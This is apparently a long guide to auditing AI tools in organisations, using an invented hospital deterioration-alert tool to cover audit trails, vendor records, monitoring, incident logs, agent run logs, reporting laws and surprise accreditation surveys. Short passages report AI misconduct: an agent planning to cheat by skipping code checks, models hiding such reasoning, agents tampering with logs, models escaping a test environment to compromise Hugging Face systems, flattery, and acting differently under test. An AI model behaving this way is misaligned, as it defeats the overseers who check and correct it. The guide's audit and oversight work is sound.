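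Governments have started to ask for similar records. *Statement 4*, part of a technical standard for government AI from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, requires agencies to make their systems auditable from end to end. It suggests recording the system's version and who changed it, why, and under what authority. But it lists these records only as things auditability "may include", so an agency could probably omit some and still claim to meet the standard.

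Ojewale and colleagues wrote a small open-source program to show that an audit trail is practical. They illustrated its use with two hypothetical cases, a bank's mortgage chatbot and an assistant that drafts doctors' notes, but did not test whether the program helps auditors find more problems. They acknowledge that a trail shows the order of events but not what caused them, and that a busy system can generate millions of records.

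Another weakness is that a trail contains only the events that someone has connected to it. If a technician can change the threshold on a screen that isn't connected, the trail will still show 0.60, so the auditor still has to check the live system.

### Earlier work on end-to-end audits

The idea of auditing AI from end to end began largely with Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. Most of them worked at Google, and they designed a procedure that a company's own auditors could use before launching a product. It has five stages:

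1. **Scoping:** the auditors establish what the system is for and whom it could harm.
2. **Mapping:** they find out who is building it and how, and begin listing the ways it could fail.
3. **Artifact collection:** they gather the documents that the developers should have produced, including descriptions of the model and its data.
4. **Testing:** they try to make the system fail, concentrating on the most serious risks.
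5. **Reflection:** they compare the results with the company's principles and agree with the developers on what to fix, or whether to abandon the product.

The documents go into a design history file, an idea Raji and colleagues took from medical device makers, who are required to keep one. In one of their hypothetical examples, auditors examine a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile. The description of the training photos shows that about 78% are of people aged 45 or under, so the auditors learn who is underrepresented before any customer uses the booth. The same kind of record would reveal the missing hospital.

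A trace starts later, when people already depend on the system, which changes how an auditor should handle missing documents. Raji and colleagues say that auditors can sometimes write these documents themselves or require the developers to write them retroactively. This is sensible before a launch, when the aim is to understand the system and fix it, but in a trace the document's absence may itself be the finding. If the hospital writes an approval for version 3.4 during the audit, the auditor should record the date it was written and still report that the wards had been using that version without approval.

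The Australian tax office completed a data ethics assessment for its work-related expenses models in December 2024, during the audit. The auditors reported the new assessment but also noted that the office had previously lacked one.

Even audits that look beyond the model rarely check how a system's parts fit together. Of the 58 works that Davis and colleagues selected from 4,259 documents, 10% assessed compatibility, which includes checking that connected programs are running matching versions. About 9% assessed completeness, which can include whether an audit covers the full range of places where a system operates. About 7% assessed oversight, or whether it is clear who has authority to make decisions. Similar checks would expose the unapproved version and the missing hospital.

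The searches ended in November 2024 and mainly covered academic databases, so they may have missed what companies and public auditors do in practice. Public auditors have since produced practical material, including the UK National Audit Office's *AI auditing tool*, a checklist-based catalogue and helper tool made with the audit offices of Brazil, Finland, Germany, Norway and the Netherlands. It covers evaluation before launch and the control of later changes.

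### When the supplier has the records

A hospital that buys an AI tool rarely has the tool's full history. The vendor knows what data it used to train version 3.4, why it changed the model and how its own tests went. If the vendor built the tool on another company's model, it may not know much about that model, and getting access to the model's developer is even harder.

Only about a quarter of the works Davis and colleagues reviewed discussed involving outside vendors. Suppliers and the organisations using their models rarely worked together to trace the whole chain. One reviewed work was an ethics audit of the drug company AstraZeneca, whose outside partners had supplied training data and models. The auditors examined how this dependence limited what they and the company could check.

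Davis and colleagues argue that trade secrets need not prevent access, since regulators in a joint international programme for auditing medical devices get full access to the systems they audit. But a hospital lacks regulators' legal powers, so it has to negotiate access, preferably before it signs the contract. The Joint Commission and CHAI suggest reserving the right to audit vendors' compliance with data use agreements. That right would help an auditor check what the vendor did with patients' data, but it might not entitle the hospital to see how the vendor tested its model, so the contract should cover that separately.

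Ojewale and colleagues propose that a vendor unwilling to share its full records give the customer a signed summary. This would contain the version number, digital fingerprints of the files and short statements, for example that the vendor completed certain tests. The auditor could then confirm that the summary refers to the version on the wards and that nobody has altered it, but would have to trust the vendor that the tests were adequate.

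The hospital can also run versions 3.2 and 3.4 on data from the same past patients and compare the warnings. This would show how the tool's behaviour changed, though not why. If the vendor no longer supplies version 3.2, the hospital can use the scores that version gave at the time, if it kept both the scores and the readings they were based on.

If none of this fills the gap, the auditor should report where the records ran out, whom they asked and what they could not determine as a result. Davis and colleagues cite an audit of the hiring platform Pymetrics whose auditors considered it just as important to understand what they were not auditing. In the invented example, the finding might read:

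> On 3 March, the wards were running version 3.4 with an alert threshold of 0.70. The hospital group had approved version 3.2 with a threshold of 0.60, and has no record of approving either change. On 10 March, the vendor declined to provide its test results for version 3.4, and the hospital group has not tested this version. We could not determine whether version 3.4 detects deteriorating patients as well as version 3.2 did.

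The auditor can't conclude from this that version 3.4 is unsafe or that the vendor never tested it. If the group's rules require it to hold test results for every version it uses, it has broken them, even if the vendor is to blame for the missing results. If no rule requires this, the missing results limit the audit but aren't a breach. In either case, if the rules require approval for updates, the hospital broke that rule, because it didn't need the vendor's records to find out which version was running on its own wards.

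## Tracing daily use and the handling of failures

The auditor also has to visit the wards, because version and approval records can't show what a nurse does when a warning appears at 3 a.m. The auditor should follow some failures from start to finish to learn whether the hospital can reliably notice when the tool misses patients.

### What people do with the output

The auditor begins with the intended use described in the approval file. For the invented alert tool, suppose a nurse should see each warning within five minutes, check the patient and decide whether to call a doctor. The auditor watches part of a day shift and part of a night shift and notes how practice differs from this. Nurses may have muted the sound. Doctors may be using the score to decide who gets an intensive care bed, although nobody tested it for that.

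Unplanned uses like this are hard to judge. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that an audit may cover only reasonable use, which leaves open what counts as reasonable. Knowing how common the use is helps. If one doctor used the score that way once, the hospital may need better training, but if three wards do it every day, it has become one of the tool's uses and someone should assess it.

Staff may follow the procedure more closely than usual while an auditor is watching, so the auditor also needs interviews and records. Interviews work best with one user at a time, no manager in the room, and questions about particular events. A user can more easily recite the policy in answer to "Do you respond to warnings?" than to "Show me the last warning you disregarded."

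The auditor can then draw a random sample of outputs from before the visit and look up what people did next. Suppose the auditor draws 30 warnings and finds from the patients' notes that nurses called a doctor after 12, checked the patient but took no further action after 10, and left no record of a response to 8. The 10 cases with no further action are overrides, meaning decisions that went against the tool's output. The 8 cases with no record are unclear, because the nurse may have ignored the warning or responded without writing it down.

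In the invented month from the previous section, 80% of the tool's warnings were false alarms, so a nurse who overrides one is usually right. The auditor should therefore look for cases where a nurse overrode a warning and the patient did get worse, and ask what the nurse knew at the time.

A very low override rate isn't necessarily good news either, since staff may be accepting whatever the tool produces. In one hypothetical case from Ojewale and colleagues, a health system notices a cluster of patients whose abnormal test results were followed up late. Doctors had used an AI assistant to draft many of the visit notes, so the investigators need to know how often doctors accepted the drafts with minimal edits. Time stamps would help, since a doctor who approves a two-page draft four seconds after opening it has not read it.

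### What monitoring should show

Monitoring is the organisation's own routine checking of a live system. Among other things, it should catch drift, which is a change in performance as conditions change. A hospital might begin admitting older patients or buy new blood pressure monitors, and the alert tool could then miss more people even though nobody had changed the software. The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI advise hospitals to check tools that inform clinical decisions more often than administrative ones, and to discuss during contract negotiations who will do the monitoring.

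In a trace, the auditor asks to see the last few monitoring reports, then asks who read them and what result would have made that person act. If nobody can name such a result, the hospital is collecting numbers without using them as a control.

The limit for action has to allow for chance. If a tool normally catches a share p of deteriorating patients, and n patients deteriorate in a month, the monthly figure will typically vary by about one standard error:

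SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p at 75% and n at 60, the standard error is about 5.6 percentage points. A fall to 60% would be more than two and a half standard errors, so it would need an explanation. On a single ward with 12 such patients, the standard error is 12.5 points, so the same fall could easily be chance. The hospital would have to combine several months of data before drawing conclusions about one ward.

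An update or a changed setting, rather than drift, may explain a fall in performance. Either one lowers performance overnight, whereas drift often does so gradually. In the invented example, the unapproved rise in the threshold from 0.60 to 0.70 would explain the whole fall, and a daily chart of warnings would probably show a sudden drop.

Monitoring is also difficult when nobody knows the right answer. Vadlamani and colleagues note that the true outcome may arrive late or never. With the alert tool, if a nurse responds quickly to a warning and the patient recovers, the record can look like a false alarm. A hospital that counts only outcomes would therefore score some of its most useful warnings as mistakes. Recording what the nurse did helps, although some cases will remain ambiguous.

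### Following a complaint forward

If a nurse reports that a patient got worse without a warning, the auditor starts with triage, when someone decides how serious the report is and who should handle it. The auditor asks that person to explain the rating and reads several other reports they rated as minor. The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend treating AI problems, including near misses and major drops in performance after an update, as patient safety events. If the reporting form has no place for AI problems, staff may file them as ordinary computer faults.

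To find the cause, investigators have to reconstruct what was running at the time. In the other hypothetical case from Ojewale and colleagues, a customer follows a bank chatbot's mortgage advice and later learns that the product was unsuitable. The bank needs to know which model version, prompt templates and settings were active during that conversation, and who authorised any emergency changes. Without those records, it can test only today's chatbot, which may behave differently.

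Even a developer with full records may be unsure what caused a failure. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) cite an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI thought the problem might have come from a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. An auditor reading an investigation should therefore ask which other causes the investigators considered and how they ruled them out.

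After checking that the fix reached the other wards, the auditor asks who the hospital told about the failure. Those who needed to know may include the patient, the nurses on other wards and the supplier, whose other customers could have the same fault.

Finally, the auditor checks whether anyone retested the system after the change. The retest should cover the case that failed and a wide range of others, since a change that restores one patient's warning could overwhelm the ward with false alarms. If the technician marked the complaint "resolved" on the day of the change and nobody tested the system afterwards, the hospital doesn't know whether it has solved the problem.

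### Working backward from a fix

An auditor who follows only complaints will miss failures that nobody reported. Starting from a fix or a rollback to an earlier version can uncover some of them. The auditor chooses a change from the technical records and asks what prompted it, when the problem began, and how long the hospital took to act.

In September 2024, Anthropic added an instruction for Claude 3.5 Sonnet not to describe news from after its training cutoff as unverified or rumours. Ezell and colleagues suggest that the model may have been giving users confusing answers about recent events. Outsiders can only infer the failure from the fix, but an auditor inside the company could ask for the user reports behind the change and the date of the earliest one.

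In the invented hospital group, suppose that the auditor finds a repair of 30 January to the connection that sends blood pressure readings to the alert tool. Working backward gives these dates:

| Date | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January | Readings from one ward stop reaching the tool | |
| 9 January | A nurse contacts the help desk | 5 |
| 23 January | The help desk tells the safety office | 14 |
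| 30 January | A technician repairs the connection | 7 |

The ward went without a working tool for 26 days, although the safety office could truthfully report that the hospital fixed the fault in seven. More than half of the 26 days passed between the help desk and the safety office, so hiring faster technicians would not have helped much.

Some changes are improvements rather than responses to a failure. But if a technician remembers a serious fault and the hospital has no report of it, the auditor has found both a failure and a gap in the log.

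### When the failure log is empty

An empty failure log is weak evidence that a tool is safe, because people may not have noticed or reported its failures. Sometimes an organisation finds failures only by searching for them. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents, across six runs, in which its models had unintentionally reached other organisations' live systems. These were a developer's tests rather than ordinary use, but a hospital's old alerts could also contain rare failures that nobody has noticed.

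The auditor can check the safety log against help-desk tickets. In the invented example, staff filed 40 tickets about the alert tool in the month for which the auditor already has every patient's score. The auditor reads all 40, because a search for "missed alert" would not find a ticket worded "pager quiet all night". Six tickets concern missed alerts, each for a different patient, and only two reached the safety log. The help desk closed the other four because it found no technical fault.

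The auditor looks up the six patients' scores:

| Highest score before the patient got worse | Tickets | Likely explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.60 | 2 | The approved threshold would have missed the patient too | Whether the committee knew how many patients it would miss |
| From 0.60 to just below 0.70 | 3 | The unapproved threshold prevented a warning | Who can restore the approved setting or approve the new one |
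| 0.70 or above | 1 | The tool issued a warning that did not reach the nurse | The program that delivers warnings |

Nobody could have learned this from the safety log alone. The middle row links the unapproved threshold to three patients, and the case of the patient in the last row reveals a delivery fault that a test of the model would miss. The auditor should tell the hospital about both problems the same day, without waiting for the final report.

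The tickets also show how incomplete the log is. In that month, 24 patients got worse without scoring high enough for a warning, and another patient's warning never arrived. That makes at least 25 missed alerts, of which the log recorded 2 and the tickets covered 6. The tool itself failed to flag 24 of the 60 patients who got worse, or 40%. The auditor shouldn't report 15% (6 out of 40) as the tool's failure rate, because that is only the share of tickets about missed alerts.

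None of this shows that a missed alert harmed anyone. A nurse may have noticed the patient's condition without the tool, and the auditor would need the patient's notes to find out. But if the hospital requires staff to log missed alerts, the four they didn't log are clear evidence of a problem in how it handles failures.

When a system decides what people receive, such as benefits or jobs, appeals can serve the same purpose as tickets. A successful appeal is good evidence of a wrong decision. But appeals are one-sided, because someone who wrongly receives a payment is unlikely to complain, and someone who is refused may not know that software was involved.

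The auditor can also check supplier notices. If the vendor warned its customers about a fault in version 3.4 and the hospital has no record of checking for it, the lack of reported failures is weak evidence that none occurred. The auditor can look for signs of the fault in the hospital's own data.

If none of these sources reveals a failure, the hospital can rehearse one. On a test copy of the alert tool, a technician enters readings for a fictional patient who is getting worse and blocks the warning. The auditor gives a nurse the patient's chart and checks whether the nurse notices the missing warning, knows where to report it, and reaches someone with the authority to switch the tool off. The rehearsal can expose simple problems, such as an emergency contact who left the hospital last year.

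A rehearsal can't show how staff would respond to an unexpected failure, because they know that something is about to go wrong. The exercise is also probably on a weekday, with the right people available, and it covers only a failure that somebody thought of. The auditor should report it as a rehearsal, not as proof that the hospital handles real failures well. The hospital should never block warnings on the live system for an exercise, because staff could miss a warning about a real patient.

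### Run logs and permissions for AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or an email account. The mistake that causes a failure may come long before anyone sees the result, so the auditor needs a run log, the agent's time-stamped record of its own steps.

Ezell and colleagues propose a way to analyse such failures that draws on accident investigation in fields such as aviation. They treat an incident as the end of a chain of causes. Some causes are part of the system, such as its training or standing instructions. Others come from the situation, such as an unclear request or an unavailable tool. These lead to errors in what the agent observes, how it understands the task, what it decides, or how it carries that out.

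Suppose that the invented hospital group also has an agent that books follow-up appointments, and that a patient with an abnormal scan never received one. The auditor would need several records:

| Record | What the auditor can learn |
|---|---|
| The request and everything the agent read | Whether it had the scan report, and whether any document contained hidden instructions |
| The agent's written reasoning | Whether it misread the report as normal |
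| Each use of a tool, in order, with the inputs and the reply | Whether it chose the wrong clinic, or the booking system returned an error |
| The account and permissions behind each use | Whether it was allowed to book at that clinic |
| Versions of the model, instructions and connecting software | Whether something had recently changed |

The details of tool use matter because similar failures can have different causes. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting agents' security incidents, separates a tool that malfunctions from an agent that picks the wrong tool, gives it the wrong input or uses tools in the wrong order. It also recommends recording the identity used for each action, which helps investigators tell whether accounts were badly managed or the agent got around its access controls. The record should also include who gave the instruction, since an agent can faithfully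 carry out a dangerous request from an authorised user.

The agent's written reasoning is useful but not fully reliable. Ezell and colleagues describe a test in which an OpenAI agent's reasoning plainly included a plan to cheat by skipping checks on its code. They also cite research showing that penalising a model for such reasoning during training can lead it to hide the behaviour. The auditor should therefore compare the reasoning with what the agent did.

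A second log makes failures easier to trace. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) explains that a deployer's logs may be better for understanding how a tool affects the agent's overall behaviour, while the tool provider's logs may show more about the tool's own effects. If the hospital's run log records a successful booking but the booking system has no appointment, the auditor knows to examine the booking step. Some records should also be inaccessible to the agent. Greenblatt (2026), who helped investigate a large incident involving OpenAI's agents, reports that the agents tried to tamper with logs.

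The auditor should check permissions separately, even if nothing has gone wrong. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent that had remote access to a user's computer and changed the system until the machine was unusable. The auditor can list everything the booking agent is allowed to do and compare the list with what the agent did last month. If the agent can cancel operations but has never needed to, the hospital should remove that permission.

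Full run logs may contain patients' details, so the hospital can't simply publish them or attach them to every incident report. Ezell and colleagues distinguish between what a report should include and what developers and deployers should keep for investigators who ask. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR, which evaluates AI models, wants outside investigators to be able to interview staff, run the models and reproduce the behaviour, as well as see records. An auditor at a hospital is unlikely to get that much access from a vendor, but can ask to repeat the failed task on a test system.

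### Legal duties to log and report

The European Union's AI Act will require some of these records for high-risk systems. Providers, the Act's term for developers that put a system on the market or into service under their own name, must build in automatic logging. Deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect in July, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as hiring tools, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

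A high-risk system already in use by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. An auditor might therefore find that two similar tools in one organisation are subject to different legal duties, depending on when each came into use and how much its design has changed since.

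The European Union's *Article 73* requires providers to report serious incidents. It formally applied from 2 August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems start on later dates, so providers probably have nothing to report until then. Once the duty takes effect, a provider must investigate each incident, assess the risk and correct the problem. Before telling the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the cause. Auditors can already apply the same principle by checking whether staff saved the settings and logs before making a repair.

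The AI Act counts harm that a system causes indirectly. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance* explains that this could include a wrong AI analysis that harms a patient only through a doctor's later decision. For AI in medical devices, however, the Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights law, and injuries to patients fall under the separate medical-device rules. Deployers must also inform the provider "immediately", which the draft guidance interprets as within 24 hours, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

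The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required a report in this case but might not in future ones.

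KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) compares laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted for developers of the largest models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The laws cover "critical safety incidents", such as a model deceiving its developer to escape controls. They would not require a hospital to report that its alert tool had missed a patient.

| Law | Who reports | Usual deadline | Shorter deadline |
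|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider | 15 days | 10 days for a death; 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| California | Developer of a frontier model | 15 days | 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York | Developer of a frontier model | 72 hours | 24 hours for the same risk |
| Illinois | Developer of a frontier model | 72 hours | 24 hours for the same risk |

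These are maximum periods, and the start date matters. Under the EU rule, the 15 days run from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The California statute, reproduced by Counsel Stack, counts from discovery. An organisation could argue that it wasn't aware of a failure until its safety office opened a file, even if a nurse had told the help desk much earlier. The auditor doesn't have to settle this legal question, but should record both dates. In the invented blood pressure fault, they were 14 days apart, so one day of a 15-day limit would remain if the period began with the nurse's ticket.

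## Advance notice and prepared evidence

Even a tool drawn at random may not stay typical once staff know it was chosen. Suppose the invented hospital group had learned a week in advance that the auditor would trace its alert tool. A manager could have coached the nurses on how to answer warnings. A technician might have noticed the threshold of 0.70 and reset it to the approved 0.60. The safety office could have written its overdue monitoring reports, and the head nurse could have put the most experienced staff on the shift the auditor planned to watch.

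Most of this would have been good for patients, and nobody would have had to lie. But the auditor would have seen a tool that had just received a week of special attention, which the group's other 149 tools had not.

Hospitals have had decades to learn how to prepare for assessments. Scanlan, Flenady and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety*, list tactics that earlier writers have described: rostering the most compliant staff, distracting assessors from weak areas, building friendly relationships with them, and arranging the timetable to keep problems out of their sight. The paper is a plan for a study and doesn't measure how common these tactics are. The tactics would work best on an auditor who is short of time and relies on what staff say, as some Canadian surveyors complained of having to do.

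Research suggests that arriving without warning, as the Joint Commission has done since 2006, solves only part of the problem.

### Deaths during survey weeks

Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals*, tested whether patients fare differently while surveyors are in the building. Using Medicare records from 1,984 hospitals that the Joint Commission surveyed between 2008 and 2012, they compared patients admitted during a survey week with those admitted in the three weeks before or after it. Hospitals didn't know the survey date in advance, so the two groups should have been alike, and they were similar in their characteristics, reasons for admission and procedures.

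| Hospitals | Deaths within 30 days, survey weeks | Deaths within 30 days, other weeks | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7.03% | 7.21% | 0.12 points (0.01 to 0.22) |
| Major teaching hospitals | 5.93% | 6.41% | 0.38 points (0.03 to 0.74) |

After adjustment for the remaining differences between patients, all hospitals together had about one fewer death per 830 admissions in survey weeks, or roughly 290 fewer among the 244,787 admissions in those weeks. The confidence interval for that total runs from about 25 to 540 fewer deaths, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. To check whether the fall could be due to chance, the researchers shuffled the survey dates 1,000 times. The real fall was larger than 99.5% of the changes from shuffled dates.

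Deaths fell during the survey weeks and returned to their earlier level afterward. The researchers suspect that staff were more vigilant because they were being watched. In Miller's *Under Scrutiny*, an article from Harvard Medical School, Barnett compares this to traffic slowing when drivers see a police officer ahead. But the study had no record of what staff did differently. Infection rates and most of the other safety measures it examined did not improve significantly, so the extra care apparently went into something else.

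For an auditor, the study is good evidence that people may work differently under observation even when they have had no time to prepare. The gain disappeared within weeks, so the study doesn't show that inspection improves care for long. It also doesn't show whether the surveyors found the right faults, because it didn't examine their findings. The change in deaths was small, but nurses can change how quickly they answer a warning much more easily than a hospital can change its death rate.

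### The Danish trial of surprise visits

*Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) tested whether surveyors find more faults when they arrive unannounced. The Danish researchers invited all 30 of Denmark's public hospitals, and 23 took part. They randomly assigned 12 to unannounced surveys and 11 to announced ones. At each hospital, a doctor and a nurse spent two days on tracers, rating departments on 113 indicators.

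All 23 hospitals expected an announced visit because each had a date for its closing meeting with the surveyors. According to the trial's protocol, *Unannounced or announced periodic hospital surveys* (Simonsen, Olesen and colleagues, 2015), surveyors visited the unannounced group about three months early and contacted the announced group a week before its visits to make practical arrangements.

The researchers expected about 5% of ratings in the announced group and 10% in the unannounced group to fall short of full compliance. Across 16,202 ratings, the actual figures were 3.5% and 4.0%. The estimated difference of 0.6 percentage points could easily have been due to chance (P = 0.54).

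This is the strongest evidence against relying on surprise, but it doesn't rule out a useful effect. The confidence interval allows for up to 2.5 percentage points more non-compliance under surprise visits, which would raise the announced group's 3.5% to about 6%. Managers expecting a visit also had no formal reason to prepare, because the researchers had agreed not to publish individual hospitals' results or let them affect accreditation. If the announced hospitals didn't prepare, the trial compared two groups of unprepared hospitals.

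Denmark never found out what would happen with more at stake. It had planned to use the results to decide whether to adopt unannounced surveys in 2016, but it ended mandatory accreditation for public hospitals in 2015, according to *Accreditation as a management tool*, a study of Danish hospital managers.

The Danish and American results are compatible. Barnett and colleagues compared weeks when surveyors were present with weeks when they were absent. In Denmark, surveyors visited both groups, and only the warning differed. If staff become more careful as soon as a surveyor walks in, both Danish groups would have improved by about the same amount, and the comparison would not have detected it. The studies also measured different outcomes. A hospital could prevent a few deaths through closer attention without changing its grade on any written standard.

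An auditor who arrives unannounced can therefore keep staff from preparing, but can't keep them from reacting to the visit.

### Australia's move to short notice

An earlier Australian pilot gave more support to short-notice surveys. In *An empirical test of short notice surveys in two accreditation programmes*, Greenfield, Moldovan and colleagues reported on 20 healthcare organisations and seven general practices that received two days' notice. Their ratings broadly matched those from their previous surveys, but more of them would have missed the threshold for accreditation. Surveyors were harsher on clinical care than on administration. These results may not be due to notice alone, because the participants had volunteered, the new surveys were shorter, and conditions might have changed since the previous ones.

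Since July 2023, Australian hospitals have had to accept short-notice assessments, usually with 24 hours' warning and sometimes 48. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Short notice assessments* requires assessors to spend at least 75% of their time in clinical areas. They ask for documents the hospital produces in its normal work, and the hospital doesn't have to prepare presentations.

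The table shows how many hospitals and day procedure services met every requirement at the first attempt. The figures come from the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Annual Report 2022–23* (2023), *Annual Report 2023–24* (2024) and *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025).

| Year | Announced | Short notice |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 231 of 427 (54%) | 36 of 44 (82%) |
| 2023–24 | 50 of 139 (36%) | 115 of 291 (40%) |
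| 2024–25 | 16 of 27 (59%) | 180 of 529 (34%) |

The pass rate fell between 2022–23, when most assessments were announced, and two years later, when most were short-notice. Short notice may have exposed faults that hospitals used to hide, but stricter rating rules alone could also have lowered the rate. The Australian commission tightened those rules in the same month that it made short notice mandatory. A hospital that had mostly met a requirement, with some work left to do, now had to fix the problem and be reassessed, just as if it had failed.

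Comparing the two columns within a year is also inconclusive. The hospitals assessed at short notice in 2022–23 had volunteered, and were probably confident. The 2023–24 figures count assessments by completion date, so the announced group may include many hospitals that surveyors first visited before July 2023 and that took longer to finish because they had faults to fix.

Every hospital in the table eventually gained accreditation. Those that fell short had 60 business days to fix the problems before a final assessment on a known date. Since July 2023, a hospital that falls short on more than 16% of the requirements must also be assessed again six months after accreditation, to check that the fixes have lasted. An AI auditor could likewise return once attention to the audit has faded, to check whether the approved threshold is still in place.

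Better evidence may come from Scanlan and colleagues, who are comparing safety figures and staff attitudes at two Queensland hospitals before and after each hospital's first short-notice assessment. When they reviewed the existing research for *Impact of short-notice accreditation assessments on hospitals' patient safety and quality culture* (2024), they found no study of how such assessments affect safety and staff attitudes.

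### Why old logs help

An auditor of AI has an advantage over a hospital surveyor because many AI tools have records from before anyone knew about the audit. If nurses start answering a tool's warnings faster once they know about the audit, last month's log will still show how quickly they answered then.

If the technician had reset the threshold to 0.60 before the auditor arrived, the settings screen would have looked correct. But the previous month's log would still have shown 120 patients who scored at least 0.60 but below 0.70 without triggering a warning. To hide this, somebody would have had to alter the log, which is much more serious than correcting a setting before a visit.

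Some AI models also behave differently when they recognise a test, as Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues found in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). Records of ordinary use from before the audit are therefore usually better evidence of how a model normally behaves than a demonstration arranged for the auditor.

Old logs may be incomplete, and someone with the right permissions may be able to edit them. A system may also delete them automatically, perhaps after 30 days, so a hospital can lose the evidence without anyone deciding to destroy it.

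### Securing the records before naming the tool

The auditor should first send a preservation notice, a written request to keep certain records and suspend their routine deletion. It should cover logs, settings, earlier drafts of approvals, help-desk tickets and backups, and name someone responsible for each. If a supplier holds some of the records, the hospital should forward the request to the supplier the same day. The notice should cover every tool that the auditor might trace, since a notice about the alert tool alone would reveal that the auditor had chosen it.

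A preservation notice should still allow the hospital to change its tools. If a technician finds a dangerous fault, the hospital should save a copy of the old settings and logs, then repair the fault immediately. The notice also needs an end date, because keeping patients' data longer than necessary creates a privacy risk. An auditor without legal powers can't force anyone to comply, so the audit contract should include a duty to preserve records.

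Next, the auditor needs a way to tell whether anyone has changed the records. A digital fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the code. On the day of the notice, the hospital can calculate a fingerprint for each month's log from each tool and send the auditor only the codes, without any patient data. When the auditor later opens the alert tool's log, a matching fingerprint shows that the file hasn't changed since that day.

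A better system protects records as they are written. In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each record also depends on the one before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the new record, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint, and H is the calculation that produces the new fingerprint. If someone edits or removes an old record, the fingerprints after it no longer match. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate all of them, so somebody outside the hospital's IT department should regularly receive a copy of the latest fingerprint. Even then, the chain can't show that a record was true when someone wrote it.

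Once the records are secure, the auditor can tell the hospital the week of the visit but not which tool was drawn. Staff can then arrange passes, computer access and a room without knowing which tool to prepare. The auditor names the tool at the opening meeting and goes straight to the ward and the settings screen. If access has to be arranged separately for each tool, the auditor can request it for ten tools and trace only three.

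The auditor then compares the tool's condition before and after the hospital heard about the audit. A backup from before the notice can supply the earlier settings. If the invented hospital group had learned of the choice a week early, the comparison might have looked like this:

| Evidence | Before the hospital knew | After it knew |
|---|---|---|
| Alert threshold | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Warnings that a nurse opened within five minutes | 117 of 180 (65%) | 41 of 45 (91%) |
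| Monthly monitoring reports on file for the past year | 4 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

The rise from 65% to 91% is unlikely to be due to chance, so the auditor should report 65% as the usual figure and describe the change. The eight new monitoring reports may contain accurate numbers, but nobody could have acted on them at the time. These differences don't prove that anyone meant to deceive the auditor. A technician may have reset the threshold during maintenance planned months earlier, so the auditor should ask for the work order before drawing a conclusion.

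### What surprise costs

An auditor who arrives without warning may find that the analyst who tested the tool is on leave, the vendor's engineer needs a week's notice, and the privacy officer has to approve access to the logs. The auditor could then conclude that a control is missing when only the person who can explain it is away. For example, the hospital may have tested version 3.2 thoroughly, but only the analyst knows where the results are. That is a weakness, but a much smaller one than not having tested the tool.

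These difficulties may be manageable. The Danish surveyors reported no shortage of time, data or staff during the trial, and hospital managers and staff reacted well to the unannounced visits. But those visits involved people who were mostly on the wards anyway, while an AI trace depends more on a few specialists and on suppliers in other cities.

Australia's rules include several sensible compromises. A hospital can ask to exclude certain dates, but under guidance from the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care (2024), it should provide evidence that an assessment on those dates would directly affect patients or that patients would be unavailable. Assessors have five extra days to interview patients' representatives they couldn't reach during the visit. If an outbreak or a closed road makes a visit unsafe, the accrediting agency must ask the commission to confirm a delay,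 so the hospital can't postpone the visit on its own.

An AI auditor can divide the work similarly. Settings, screens and ward routines are easy to change, so the auditor should examine them on the first day, without warning. Interviews with the analyst and the vendor can wait a week, because by then the auditor will have the records needed to check their answers. If the hospital takes nine days to provide a log, the auditor should report the delay and the reason for it, and check the log against the fingerprint taken on the day of the notice. Without that fingerprint, the auditor can't rule out that someone edited the log in the meantime.

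## From a few traces to a finding about the organisation

The invented hospital group may accept that its alert tool was running an unapproved version with an unapproved threshold, but say this was a one-off, perhaps because a technician skipped a form. However, the process that should stop unapproved updates could also be failing for dozens of tools. Both explanations fit a single trace, so the auditor has to test other tools to tell which is right.

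### From the gap to the shared control

The auditor names the control that should have caught the problem, lists the other systems that depend on that control, and tests some of them. Hospital surveyors do something similar in a second-generation tracer. The table shows where this could lead, starting from gaps described earlier in the example.

| Gap in the traced tool | Control that should have caught it | What else depends on that control |
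|---|---|---|
| Nobody approved version 3.4 or the threshold of 0.70 | Change approval, in which a committee signs off each update or new setting before it goes live | All 120 registered tools |
| One hospital supplied no test data | A check before a tool goes live at a new site | Every tool that this hospital received when it joined |
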